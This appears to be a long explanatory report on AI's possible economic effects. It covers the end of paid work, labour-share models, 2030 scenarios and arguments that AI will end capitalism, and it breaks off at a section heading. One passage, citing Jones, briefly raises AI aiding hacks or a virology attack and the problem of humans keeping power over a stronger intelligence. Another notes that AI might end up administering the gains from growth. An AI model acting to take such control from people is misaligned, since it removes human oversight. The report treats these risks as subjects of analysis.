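# Will AI end work, capitalism or civilisation, and how fast does technology change society?

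## What is being predicted, and the terms needed to follow the argument

Since the Industrial Revolution, people have repeatedly predicted that machines would end paid work, capitalism or civilisation. Recent progress in artificial intelligence (AI) has revived all three predictions, and some of the people making them run companies that build AI. Many economists and some computer scientists expect AI to change society a great deal, as electricity did, but over decades.

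Predictions about AI's effects differ widely. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, said in 2025, "We won't need humans for most things in 10 years with AI." ITIF's *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine* (2025), an essay from a US think tank on technology policy, quotes the remark but describes AI's likely effects over the next decade as modest. The gap is partly real disagreement and partly the result of people using the same words for different events and speeds.

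### Three predictions

The prediction about work is that most people will no longer be able to earn a living by working. Machines would do nearly everything employers now pay people to do, and more cheaply. Some jobs could remain (audiences might still pay to hear a human pianist), but too few to support most households.

Capitalism here means an economy in which private owners hold most productive property, markets set most prices, and most people live by selling their labour. The prediction is that another system will replace it. The labour share is the part of national income that workers receive as pay, about 60 percent in the United States. The rest goes to the owners of capital, which means the machines, buildings, computers and software used in production.

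The prediction about civilisation is that humanity will die out, or will survive but permanently lose control of its future. *VET* (Morris, 2026), a scheme for sorting public arguments about AI, separates existential risks, which would mean literal extinction, from catastrophic risks, which would harm many people. Catastrophic risks often involve someone misusing AI to make weapons or commit serious cybercrime. Permanent loss of control falls outside Morris's definition of existential risk, but it belongs with extinction because humanity would have no second chance after either.

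AI could end work, capitalism or civilisation without ending the other two. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a case in which work ends but ownership stays as it is. Machines do every economically valuable task better than people, and the gains go to a narrow group, such as the owners of AI laboratories and data centres, unless governments redistribute them. *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, summarises a related result from the economist Pascual Restrepo. In his model, the labour share of income approaches zero even though people keep some part in the economy.

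Such an economy would keep private property and market prices, but hardly anyone would live by selling labour. Depending on how much weight one gives to wages, this could be called the end of capitalism or an extreme form of it, but people's lives would be the same under either name. Predicting the end of capitalism adds something to predicting the end of work only if private ownership or markets would also disappear.

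The opposite combination existed in the Soviet Union, which had almost no private capital and jobs for nearly everyone. AI might make that kind of central planning work better. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that markets beat central planners because the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among millions of people. Agrawal and colleagues report an argument by Brynjolfsson and Hitzig that AI could gather and process enough of this knowledge for planners to do better than markets. People could still have jobs under such a planner, as they did in the Soviet Union.

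Civilisation could end while everyone still has a job. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) explains why the danger might come before the benefits. Production depends on weak links, which are necessary tasks that improve slowly and so limit the output of everything that depends on them. Large economic gains have to wait until machines take over the vast majority of these tasks, but an attacker may need to break only one. An AI that is superhuman at software engineering but useless as a nurse or a plumber could still help someone hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. In slides for a related lecture, Jones imagines a virus more lethal than Ebola that causes no symptoms for three months, so people would spread it at work before they knew they were ill. The slides also describe the problem of keeping power indefinitely over an intelligence stronger than our own, which is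 a danger even without a human attacker.

Ending paid work requires AI, and probably robots, with a very wide range of abilities, while a catastrophe could come from AI that is highly capable in just one dangerous field. The predictions can also overlap. Elon Musk, whom Morris cites as an example of AI hype, has predicted that AI and robotics will make work and money irrelevant within about a decade. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* mentions the possibility that the AI itself ends up administering the gains from growth, in which case the end of work would also involve some loss of human control.

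### What "transformative" means

Much of the literature uses the term transformative AI. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. This definition is based on the size of the effect and leaves open what the AI can do and whether it resembles a human mind. Karnofsky gave several ways AI might qualify. It could do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned more than half of the world's wages, without human help and at a cost similar to that of human workers. It could replace human scientists in developing another technology that brings about such a transition. Or it could transform surveillance or warfare on the same scale.

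Superintelligence, a narrower idea, is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task. A superintelligent system would very likely be transformative, but a system could be transformative through a few abilities and remain poor at the rest. Some writers define transformative AI more strictly than Karnofsky did. *Redistributive Policies* reserves the term for AI that can do all valuable work better than people, which builds the end of paid work into the definition. This report uses the broader sense, AI whose effects are comparable to those of the Industrial Revolution.

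The share of tasks automated is a poor measure of whether AI is transformative, because the list of tasks keeps changing as people find new things to do. In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2024) discuss a proposal to set the threshold at 80 percent of human tasks, and point out that machines have probably already taken over more than 80 percent of what people did in 1800.

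### Three speeds

A forecast that AI will "move fast" can refer to its abilities, its adoption, or its effects on output, jobs and institutions. Abilities can advance faster than adoption and effects. Morris reports that self-driving cars exist and have a better safety record than human drivers, but public distrust, regulation and missing infrastructure have kept them to a few cities. Effects can also be slow after quick adoption. For example, a laboratory may use AI to find candidate drugs in far less time, then wait years for trials and approval.

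Economists call the spread of a technology through firms, households and institutions diffusion. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the research institute of the AI company Anthropic, show by simple arithmetic why it matters. Their model multiplies the share of work tasks that AI can affect, the share of instances of those tasks in which people actually use it, and the productivity gain in each instance. For 2030 their modest scenario sets these at 0.2, 0.2 and 0.30, and their extreme scenario at 0.5, 0.6 and 0.80. (The gains are logarithms: 0.30 means about 35 percent more output, 0.80 somewhat more than double.)

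Each number differs between the two scenarios by at most a factor of three, but the products, 0.012 and 0.24, differ by a factor of twenty. The gains in gross domestic product (GDP), the total output of the economy, differ by about as much. GDP ends up 1.6 percent above its path without AI in the modest scenario and 32 percent above it in the extreme one. If AI had the abilities and gains of the extreme scenario but people adopted it only as widely as in the modest one, the product would be two thirds lower than in the extreme scenario. Two people who agree about what AI will be able to do in 2030 can therefore still expect very different economies if they disagree about how widely people will adopt it.

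AI adoption is hard to measure. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, discusses a US Census Bureau survey in which 3.7 percent of businesses reported using AI in September 2023 and about 10 percent in late 2025. The figure then jumped to about 18 percent because the Bureau began asking about any business function instead of only the production of goods and services. Adoption is much higher among large firms. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, charted Census figures in which 40.7 percent of firms with 250 or more employees reported using AI by October 2026. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries and found that 69 percent of firms used AI.

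These figures can count a firm as a user even if most of its work goes on as before. The executives in the last survey used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the past three years. Because a firm that uses AI may use it for little of its work, Korinek and colleagues estimate that actual use in mid-2026 was only a tenth of the work that AI can affect. They put that work at 14 percent of all tasks, so AI had a part in about 1.4 percent. Their scenarios all start from this point and hardly differ until after 2027, so the small effects in national statistics so far are consistent with either a lasting small effect or the beginning of a very large one.

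### The two percent line

Average income per person in the United States has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years. Growth departed from that rate at times, including during the Great Depression and the Second World War, but returned to it afterward. Electric light, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, the transistor, the personal computer and the internet all arrived during that time. None of them appears to have changed the long-run rate, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), which draws on Jones's essay.

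Jones sets out two readings of that record. AI may be the next in a line of great inventions that were all needed just to keep growth from slowing, in which case growth would continue at 2 percent. Or AI may differ from them because it can take over thinking, including the thinking that produces new inventions, in which case growth would accelerate. Jones considers a gradual acceleration distinctly possible.

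Small differences in growth rates lead to large differences in income over a working life. If income grows at a steady annual rate g, it doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years.

| Annual growth | Years to double | Income after 35 years, as a multiple of today's |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 35 | 2 |
| 5 percent | 14 | 5.5 |
| 15 percent | 5 | 133 |

When income grows 2 percent a year, people are about twice as rich as their parents were at the same age. A child would see income double several times before leaving school if it grew 15 percent a year. Economists call growth explosive when it is many times the usual 2 percent. Brynjolfsson and colleagues list growth of 30 percent a year, a doubling in under three years, as one proposed threshold for transformative AI.

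Korinek and colleagues give three scenarios, in which total GDP grows by 2.4, 5.4 and 15.4 percent in 2030. For comparison, growth was 4.7 percent in the fastest year of the 1990s internet boom. In their model, total GDP grows slightly faster than income per person because the labour force grows too. They assign no probabilities to the scenarios and leave out rapid progress in robotics.

Faster growth may not raise workers' incomes. In the extreme scenario, the labour share falls from 60 to 45 percent while GDP rises to 1.32 times its level without AI. Since 0.45 × 1.32 is about 0.60, workers as a group receive almost the same income as they would have without AI, and all the extra income goes to owners of capital. A falling labour share can therefore mean lower, unchanged or higher total pay, depending on how fast GDP grows.

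Output per hour can rise because workers are more skilled or have more equipment. Total factor productivity is what remains after subtracting both effects, as RAND, a US research organisation, explains. A bakery raises it by selling more bread with the same staff and ovens because someone has found a better way to organise the night shift. Economists use it as their main gauge of technological progress. Spending on data centres can lift GDP for several years, but that increase is little evidence of whether AI has made the rest of the economy more productive.

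### AI at the end of 2026

As of December 2026, AI agents, systems that carry out long series of steps without supervision, often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have also helped settle famous open problems in mathematics. Their results are weaker when nobody can check the answer quickly. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They had leading agents write research papers, which expert reviewers rejected.

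### Four views and where they part

Three of the views in this debate are predictions that AI will end paid work, that it will end capitalism, and that it will end human civilisation. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, states the last of these most starkly. The fourth view is that AI will change society over decades. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor named this view "normal technology" in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal too, so the word is not meant to belittle AI.

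These camps do not divide neatly into optimists and pessimists. Kapoor and colleagues observe that many heads of AI companies and some of the industry's strongest critics assume that a sufficiently capable AI would overcome the organisational and regulatory obstacles that slowed earlier technologies. Kapoor and colleagues reject this assumption, though they expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly.

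People disagree partly about history, over whether technologies ever leap far ahead of their earlier trend or whether apparent leaps turn out to be many small improvements. They also disagree about economics. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces much of the dispute to weak links, which economists think seriously slow growth. On that view, AI might raise output by only about 4 percent by 2040, whereas many AI researchers expect large effects within decades or even years.

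Those researchers often have in mind recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI does the research that produces better AI. If the loop works, today's rate of progress is a poor guide to next year's. People also disagree about how to read employment figures that show little change. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* warns that lasting effects would probably take years to appear in the data, so their absence is weak evidence for either side. Some people think the long record of failed predictions about machines counts heavily against the new ones. Others give it little weight because no earlier machine could do what AI may come to do.

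## The view that AI will end paid work

Economists who study automation usually treat a job as a bundle of tasks. A nurse, for example, checks on patients, draws blood, records vital signs and orders supplies. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a plain-language companion to the scenarios of Korinek and colleagues, uses nursing to show that a job can outlast many of its tasks. Nurses hardly ever write charts by hand any more, and they now monitor patients remotely, which nobody did thirty years ago, but hospitals still employ them.

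People who expect AI to end paid work can accept all of this. They argue that automation left work for people because machines could do only some tasks, and that a sufficiently general AI would remove that limit.

### Why past automation left work for people

In the task model, employers give each task to people or to machines, whichever costs less. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) summarises a version by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo that much recent research builds on. In this version, a new machine has three effects. The first is displacement. If software starts ordering supplies for a hospital ward, for example, the hospital needs fewer hours of human work for that task. The second is higher productivity. Care becomes cheaper, so the hospital treats more patients and needs more of the work that software cannot do. The third is reinstatement,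 which means that people get new tasks, such as checking how well an AI decides which patients to treat first.

Reinstatement, the creation of new tasks for workers, has mattered a great deal. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that new tasks in the United States roughly kept pace with automated ones from 1947 to 1987, but appeared at about half that rate from 1987 to 2017. Korinek and colleagues use these estimates, which suggest that the effect was weakening well before modern AI.

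Workers also gained because they were scarce. Before the Industrial Revolution, land was the scarce input, and population growth kept wages near subsistence. Afterwards, factories could add machines much faster than the population grew, which made the work that only people could do increasingly valuable. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) estimates that average pay rose to about twenty times subsistence as a result, and finds no reason for labour to keep this special position once machines can do everything that people can.

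On this view, new jobs would not restore paid work. Korinek and Suh (2024) argue in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* that new jobs mostly recombine old abilities. Prompt engineering, the job of writing instructions for AI systems, consists of deciding what one wants, drafting a request, reading the result and judging whether to try again, all of which people could do long before chatbots existed. A machine that had all the underlying abilities could therefore do a new job as soon as someone thought of it. Earlier forecasters of mass unemployment, such as John Maynard Keynes and Wassily Leontief, were writing about machines that had few of these abilities.

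### Keeping a job without earning a living

People could still have paid work even if a machine were better than them at everything. Suppose a machine cooks 10 meals an hour and a person cooks one. The machine rents for 200 dollars an hour, because other businesses would pay that much to use it for something else. A machine-cooked meal then costs 20 dollars in machine time, so a restaurant gains by hiring a human cook at any wage below 20 dollars an hour. This is the principle of comparative advantage, which the economist David Ricardo used in the nineteenth century to explain why a country that is worse at producing everything can still trade.

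The cook stays employed, but can never earn more than a tenth of the machine's rent. If manufacturers build so many machines that the rent falls to 20 dollars an hour, a machine-cooked meal costs 2 dollars. No restaurant will then pay the cook more than 2 dollars an hour, even though the cook is as skilled and hard-working as before.

How poor this makes the cook depends on other prices. An hour's work buys one meal in both cases, because the price of the meal has fallen along with the wage. But the cook also needs somewhere to live, and cheap machines may do little to lower the price of land or of any service that still depends on people whom machines cannot replace.

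Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, model three kinds of workers. The pay of workers whom AI can replace, such as customer service staff and routine coders, follows the price of AI. Their pay falls in absolute terms while total output grows, though they stay employed by moving to other tasks. The pay of doctors and teachers, whom AI helps but does not replace in the model, rises in line with GDP. The pay of the engineers and researchers needed to build AI rises faster than GDP.

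### When machines can do every task

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out what happens to wages if everyone can be replaced. He assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as knowing how to turn computing power (compute) into every kind of useful work, including physical work through machines. He also assumes that each task takes a certain amount of compute, and that the economy's supply of compute is finite at any moment but grows without limit.

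Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work must expand for the economy to keep growing, and if it doesn't, its value rises without limit. His examples include producing energy, feeding people, logistics, science and national security. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed quantity while the economy grows, and its value stays within bounds. He suggests that examples include arts and crafts, hospitality, customer support, the work of judges and perhaps academic economics.

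He proves that AI eventually takes part in all bottleneck work. Compute keeps growing while the number of workers does not, so any bottleneck work left to people alone would fall further behind, and at some point it would be worthwhile to use compute there too. This holds even though Ricardo's principle might seem to imply that people should specialise in some of this work and leave the rest to machines.

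From then on, a worker is worth the compute that he or she saves. In the simplest case, where all work is bottleneck work, output is

Y = A × (Q + H).

Q is the economy's stock of compute, H is the compute needed to replicate everyone's work, and A is the output that one more unit of compute produces. Each worker earns A times the compute needed to replicate their own work. The cook's wage follows the same formula, where A is the rent on the machine and the compute needed is the machine time saved.

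Supplementary work pays less than this ceiling. People keep doing it because so many are available that their wages are too low to make automation worthwhile. Restrepo calls it an "intriguing possibility" that AI will leave much of today's work alone, though Fortune (2026) reported him as arguing that it will leave most human work alone. That outcome would not guarantee rising pay.

The labour share tends to zero because wages stop growing while output keeps growing. The share can be no larger than H / (Q + H), and Q grows without limit. Restrepo puts the human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second, all the world's computers at about 10²¹, and the long-run potential at 10⁵⁴. The combined brains of the whole population would be negligible beside that potential. But on the same figures, today's computers equal at most 100,000 brains. Compute would have to grow at least 80,000-fold to match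 eight billion people, which would take a quarter of a century or more at the pace since 2007. It would take less time if AI needed less computation than a brain to do the same work.

In *Discussion*, a response to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) summarise his result as growth that no longer depends on human labour. If half of all workers stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in Restrepo's AGI economy hardly anyone would notice.

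Restrepo also argues that workers as a group would not become poorer. Any group of workers could in principle set up a zone without AI and produce what people produced before, so in a competitive economy their total pay outside the zone must be at least as high as what they could make inside it. He acknowledges that the argument fails if production also needs land, energy or other scarce resources, because the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for them. Even then, he expects the losses to be limited, since AI would help expand the supply of these resources.

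But he starts from an economy with no compute at all, and workers today owe much of their pay to the machines they work with. Korinek and Suh include those machines, and in their model wages can collapse. They rank tasks by how much computation a machine needs to do them, and assume that machines steadily become able to do more demanding tasks. Wages rise at first, because more machines make the remaining human work more valuable. Later, so few tasks are left for people that labour is no longer scarce, and a worker earns only what a machine would earn for the same work. In one example, wages rise until machines do about 80 percent of tasks, then fall by about 85 percent before machines reach 91 percent. Rising wages early in automation would therefore be poor evidence of what happens to wages later.

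Korinek and Suh published four scenarios in March 2024. Two of the scenarios use dates from a 2023 forecast by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, who expected AGI within 5 to 20 years.

| Scenario | What machines can do | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | A constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, never all of them | Rise with output, about 2 percent a year |
| Baseline AGI | Every task after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
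| Aggressive AGI | Every task after 5 years | Collapse within a few years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks very soon, with a long tail of hard ones left over | Collapse, then recover as investment catches up |

With Korinek and Suh's parameters, output in the baseline AGI scenario ends up growing 18 percent a year, but the wage settles nearly two thirds below where it began. This scenario differs from business as usual because it assumes that human abilities have an upper limit that machines can reach. If enough tasks always remain beyond the reach of machines, wages can rise forever.

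The transition could also be hard on individual workers. Restrepo contrasts a world short of compute, where automation spreads gradually, with one short of know-how, where it spreads as soon as someone finds a working method. In the second world, people with skills that machines still lack earn large premiums, which they lose all at once when AI can do the last of their tasks.

### Scenarios for 2030

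Korinek and colleagues apply the task model to the next few years, with AI affecting only the tasks in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs). These occupations employ 62 percent of American workers. The other 38 percent do work such as construction and caring for patients at home.

The scenarios differ in AI's reach, adoption and gain per task, in how much of its work AI does without a person, and in how many new tasks appear for people. They also differ in how hard it is for laid-off cognitive workers to find jobs outside cognitive work. The modest scenario uses the historical difficulty, and the extreme one makes their search about a quarter as effective.

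| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Part of this that AI does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Pay in cognitive jobs, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
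| Pay in other jobs, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Cognitive jobs, change since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Paid work does not end even in the extreme scenario. About 88 percent of the labour force still has a job, and nearly four in five cognitive jobs remain. The unemployment rate of 11.9 percent would be higher than the annual peak of just under 10 percent after the 2008 financial crisis.

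Electricians and builders do well in the extreme scenario because the economy is richer and their labour has become relatively scarce. Cognitive workers as a group earn 31 percent less than they would have without AI. Korinek and colleagues calculate that transferring about 9 percent of GDP to these workers, about as much as the government spends on Social Security and Medicare together, would make up the loss and still leave everyone else more than 20 percent better off. They add that no government has ever made transfers of that size in response to technological change.

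Whether cognitive workers lose pay or jobs depends on how quickly wages adjust. If wages in the extreme scenario could fall freely, cognitive pay would end up 42 percent below its path without AI, with only 2.6 percent of cognitive workers unemployed. If wages were very slow to adjust, pay would hold up but 24 percent would be unemployed. The average wage of all workers depends just as much on how fast investors can add machines and data centres. It would end up 9 percent below its path without AI if they added capital slowly, and 30 percent above it if they could add any amount without driving up its cost.

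Korinek and colleagues also commissioned a survey of 10,980 US adults in August 2026. Of the respondents, 52 percent expected that by 2030 AI would be able to run a small online business with no employees as well as a skilled professional could. For making a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize, 39 percent expected AI to reach that level by 2030, while 40 percent said it never would. The median respondent thought that people would use AI for 40 percent of the tasks it could do, and that a worker displaced by AI would need about eight months to find a job in a new occupation.

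Korinek and colleagues estimated GDP and unemployment by running their model on the answers of the 3,259 respondents who had answered every question. The median results came close to the substantial scenario, with GDP 8.6 percent higher and unemployment at 4.6 percent. The median cognitive worker expected that by 2030 AI would be able to do work that fills 27 percent of their own hours, but 71 percent of knowledge work in general, judging by answers about a list of sample tasks.

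The scenarios do not include rapid progress in robotics, which matters a great deal for whether work will end. The 38 percent of workers outside cognitive jobs gain because machines cannot take over their tasks in the model. The model also leaves out the fall in demand that occurs when laid-off workers spend less and other firms respond by laying off more. It stops in 2030, when change in the extreme scenario is still accelerating, so it gives no estimate of where the labour share would settle.

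Anthropic, which published the paper, sells AI and benefits commercially if people believe that AI will be powerful. The paper's estimate of how much work AI can affect today comes from data on the use of Anthropic's own product, Claude. Restrepo, who commented on a draft, sits on the company's Economic Advisory Council, a connection he disclosed in his own paper. Anthropic does list criticisms that the authors have not yet resolved. Some reviewers doubted that exposed occupations would shrink at all, and some considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment. But more than one thought that the model underestimates how much AI could speed up technological progress.

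### What could keep human work valuable

The usual reply is that new kinds of work will appear, as they always have. This is a good reason to doubt that today's AI, which lacks many human abilities, will cause lasting mass unemployment. It is a weak argument about AI that can do every task, because such an AI could do the new work too. People would keep a permanent advantage only if new work kept requiring abilities that machines did not yet have, as in Korinek and Suh's business-as-usual scenario.

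A related reply is that some physical work will stay out of reach. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) takes its name from the observation that machines find many things hard that people find easy, such as walking over rough ground. It contains a proof that a single essential physical task could be enough to keep the labour share above zero. The proof assumes that physical work always receives a fixed fraction of income. If that fraction were 20 percent, workers would receive 20 percent of an economy of any size, and their pay would grow along with it. This reply rejects the premise that AI can do everything, so it is only as strong as the case that such a task will last. (How strongly tasks of this kind hold back growth is a separate question, which a later section covers.)

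People may also prefer to deal with other people. Restrepo doubts that they would keep this preference if AI were sufficiently better. He imagines an AI therapist that matches the best in the world, knows the patient perfectly and is available at any hour, and asks whether parents would refuse better treatment for a sick child because it lacked a human touch. If enough compute can make up for that lack, the preference raises the limit on a human therapist's pay but doesn't remove it.

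Some services, though, would still need a human however good AI became. A believer may want a human priest, and a society may insist on human judges. In these cases the human is part of what people are paying for, so AI cannot supply the same thing even if it can perform every action involved. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and show that, if there were enough of them, wages could keep growing after full automation became technically possible. The preference for human service could therefore preserve paid work in principle, but it would have to be strong and widespread enough to employ most of the people who now work in offices, shops and factories.

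Autor and Kausik (2026) argue in *Resolving the automation paradox* that a falling labour share need not be bad for workers. The average wage equals the labour share multiplied by output per hour, so it rises whenever automation increases output per hour by proportionally more than it reduces the share. They estimate that a lower labour share would raise the average wage in the United States and in all eleven other rich countries they studied. In the United States, a share 1 percent lower would go with wages about 2.4 percent higher. They attribute about 16 percent of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the falling share. These estimates assume competitive markets. If the share fell because powerful firms were holding down pay or raising prices, Autor and Kausik would expect wages to fall.

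This is a strong reply to anyone who treats a falling labour share as proof that workers are losing. In the extreme scenario for 2030, too, the labour share falls while the average wage is 9.7 percent higher than it would be without AI. But the estimates describe small changes from the labour shares of recent decades, and they cannot be extended to full automation. In Autor and Kausik's formula, a labour share of zero means a wage of zero for any given amount of capital per worker. In Restrepo's model, the wage stops rising but stays positive, because compute grows without limit as the labour share shrinks.

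Many people could also lose their work without average wages falling. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, assume that a person keeps a job as long as at least one of its core tasks needs a human. As AI improves, fewer jobs meet this condition. Workers' total income can then shrink while average pay in the remaining jobs holds steady or rises. Unlike the cook in the earlier example, who kept a job but lost the income, most people would lose both, and a few would keep both.

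## The view that AI will end capitalism

The end of paid work would not by itself end capitalism, so anyone who predicts that AI will end capitalism has to explain why private ownership or markets would also disappear. Some people argue that goods made without labour would eventually have no price. Others argue that an economy without wages would have no customers, or that governments that depend on taxing wages will have to act against the owners of machines. Other writers also assume that paid work will end, but conclude that owners would become more powerful than ever.

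### Value without labour

Karl Marx made the argument about prices in the *Grundrisse*, notebooks he wrote in 1857 and 1858 but never published. He relied on the labour theory of value, in which a good's exchange value depends on the labour time needed to produce it. Profit then comes from the hours people work beyond those needed to produce what they live on. If a weaver works ten hours a day, and it takes six hours of labour to produce her food, housing and clothes, her employer gets the other four.

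A mill owner who buys a better loom does well at first, because the cloth still sells at the old price. Once competitors have the same loom, the price falls and each metre of cloth contains less labour. Owners keep replacing labour with machines even though, in Marx's theory, labour is the only source of profit. In his notebooks, Marx expected this process to continue until knowledge built up over generations created most wealth and the hours people worked hardly mattered. Labour time could then no longer measure value, he argued, and prices and profits would lose their basis. He called this accumulated knowledge "the general productive powers of the social brain" (quoted in Ganz, 2026, *AI as “Normal Capitalism”*).

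The American historian Martin Sklar argued in 1969 that this process had already begun in the 1920s. *How AI Threatens Capitalism and Encourages Socialism* (Judis, 2026) revived his essay in November. The number of American manufacturing workers had roughly doubled between 1900 and 1920, so the working class had grown along with capital. Then electricity and the assembly line spread through the factories. Output rose sharply during the 1920s, but the number of manufacturing workers slipped from 9.0 million in 1919 to 8.8 million in 1929, and the number of farm workers fell from 11.3 to 10.5 million. Sklar used the term "disaccumulation" to describe how the stock of machines grew while the labour time needed for production stopped growing. He thought it would remain a tendency within capitalism and fully take over only under socialism.

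The figures show that productivity was rising, but they don't show that profits were losing their basis. American manufacturing employment later more than doubled, to over 19 million in 1979, and capitalism has so far outlasted this prediction and the many others that the historian Francesco Boldizzoni has traced. Judis concedes that attempts to convert labour values into prices have been "byzantine", but says that the theory is useful for describing how capitalist production organises work. That may be a fair defence of the theory, but it gives up the claim that labour time determines prices, on which the prediction depends. If that claim is false, prices need not collapse when labour time disappears.

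The British journalist Paul Mason makes an argument that relies less on Marx. In The New World's *Artificial intelligence and the end of capitalism*, he starts from the economist Paul Romer's observation that any number of people can use a piece of software or an aircraft design at once, unlike a cheeseburger. The first copy takes capital and labour to make, but further copies cost almost nothing, so competition would push the price towards zero. Only an artificial monopoly, such as a patent or copyright, keeps the price up. Mason would reward the creators and then treat their knowledge as a public good. He acknowledges that Marx abandoned the idea while working on *Capital*, but still considers it Marx's only coherent account of how capitalism might break down.

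However, monopolies of this kind can last a long time. Companies have sold software, recorded music and patented drugs for decades at far more than the cost of a copy, because governments enforce their rights. Mason gives a reason why voters might want to change those laws, but he doesn't show that the laws must fail. AI is also less like a song than his argument suggests, because every answer takes computing time. That requires chips, electricity and land for data centres, and a chip doing one company's work cannot do another's at the same time. Chips, electricity and land can keep a price however little human labour goes into them.

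Mainstream economists would add that capital can earn a return without any labour. If a robot could maintain itself and build a copy of itself every five years, anyone who borrowed it for five years could give back two robots, so competing borrowers would bid the interest rate up to about 15 percent a year. Owners would still earn that return even if a robot cost no more than a loaf of bread. This profit is impossible under the labour theory, so whether AI would destroy profits depends largely on whether that theory is right.

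### Customers without wages

The argument about customers doesn't depend on any theory of value. In *Why Capitalism Can't Survive AI, Part 1* (2026), Zack Exley, who runs a policy think tank, argues that once some companies replace their staff with AI, their rivals will have to do the same or lose business because of their higher costs. In his account, the lawyers, engineers and managers who lose their jobs are also the people whose spending supports everyone else. An Uber driver would lose work well before self-driving cars arrived, because passengers could no longer afford the ride.

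Citrini Research, a consultancy, imagined a slump of this kind in 2028, which Mason recounts in another essay, *Will AI destroy capitalism?*, in The New World. In the scenario, falling white-collar incomes also undermine a mortgage market worth $13 trillion, and each round of layoffs leads to the next.

A small example shows when this would happen. Suppose an economy has an income of 100, of which workers earn 60 and owners earn 40. Workers spend all their wages, while owners spend 20 on consumption and invest 20 in new buildings and machines. AI then replaces so many workers that total wages fall to 20, although the economy can still produce 100. If firms could sell all of that output, owners would earn 80.

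| | Spending from wages | Spending from transfers | Owners' consumption | Investment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 60 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 100 |
| Wages fall, owners spend as before | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| Owners consume more | 20 | 0 | 60 | 20 | 100 |
| Owners invest more | 20 | 0 | 20 | 60 | 100 |
| Government taxes owners and pays households | 20 | 40 | 20 | 20 | 100 |

If owners go on spending 40, firms can sell only 60. They cut production, and if wages stay at a fifth of income, workers get 12. Total spending drops to 52 and eventually settles at 50, half of what the economy could produce. Workers then earn 10 and owners earn 40, which is what owners earned before AI. Owners as a group have gained nothing by replacing workers, but no single firm could have prevented the slump by keeping its staff.

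The slump would not happen if someone spent the missing 40. Owners could buy more houses, yachts and medical care. They could also invest more, even if few people could afford the final goods, because machines can make more machines. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describe such an economy, where growth after full automation comes mainly from capital that produces more capital, and the people who save most come to own ever more of it.

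Owners might not need customers. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, an essay that deliberately explores a worst case, Carvalho (2025) imagines a rich family that owns a car factory. Today the family has to sell cars to pay for food, clothes and servants. With advanced robots, it could convert the factory to make robots that grow the food, sew the clothes and clean the house. The family could then keep its standard of living even if the rest of the population were destitute and could not buy cars.

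Governments could instead tax owners and pay households. Bringing households back to 60 would require a transfer of 40, which is half of the 80 that capital earns and would leave owners with the 40 they had before. In this example, a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) is possible if production stays at 100 and the government can collect the tax, although Exley says the arithmetic of such a scheme is impossible. It becomes easier if AI raises output. With an income of 200 and wages still at 20, capital would earn 180, and the same transfer would take 22 percent of it.

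The payments could also come from public ownership. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that companies put 50 percent of their stock into a public fund. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) opposes this idea from the left. A fund that held half of all capital would collect 40 of the 80 without any tax.

The demand argument is therefore a good reason to fear a slump, because owners might not raise their spending quickly enough and a government might take years to agree on transfers. The argument is a much weaker reason to expect the end of capitalism, which survived the Great Depression. Large transfers would still change the system a great deal, since households in the example would receive two thirds of their income from the state.

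### Governments that live on taxing wages

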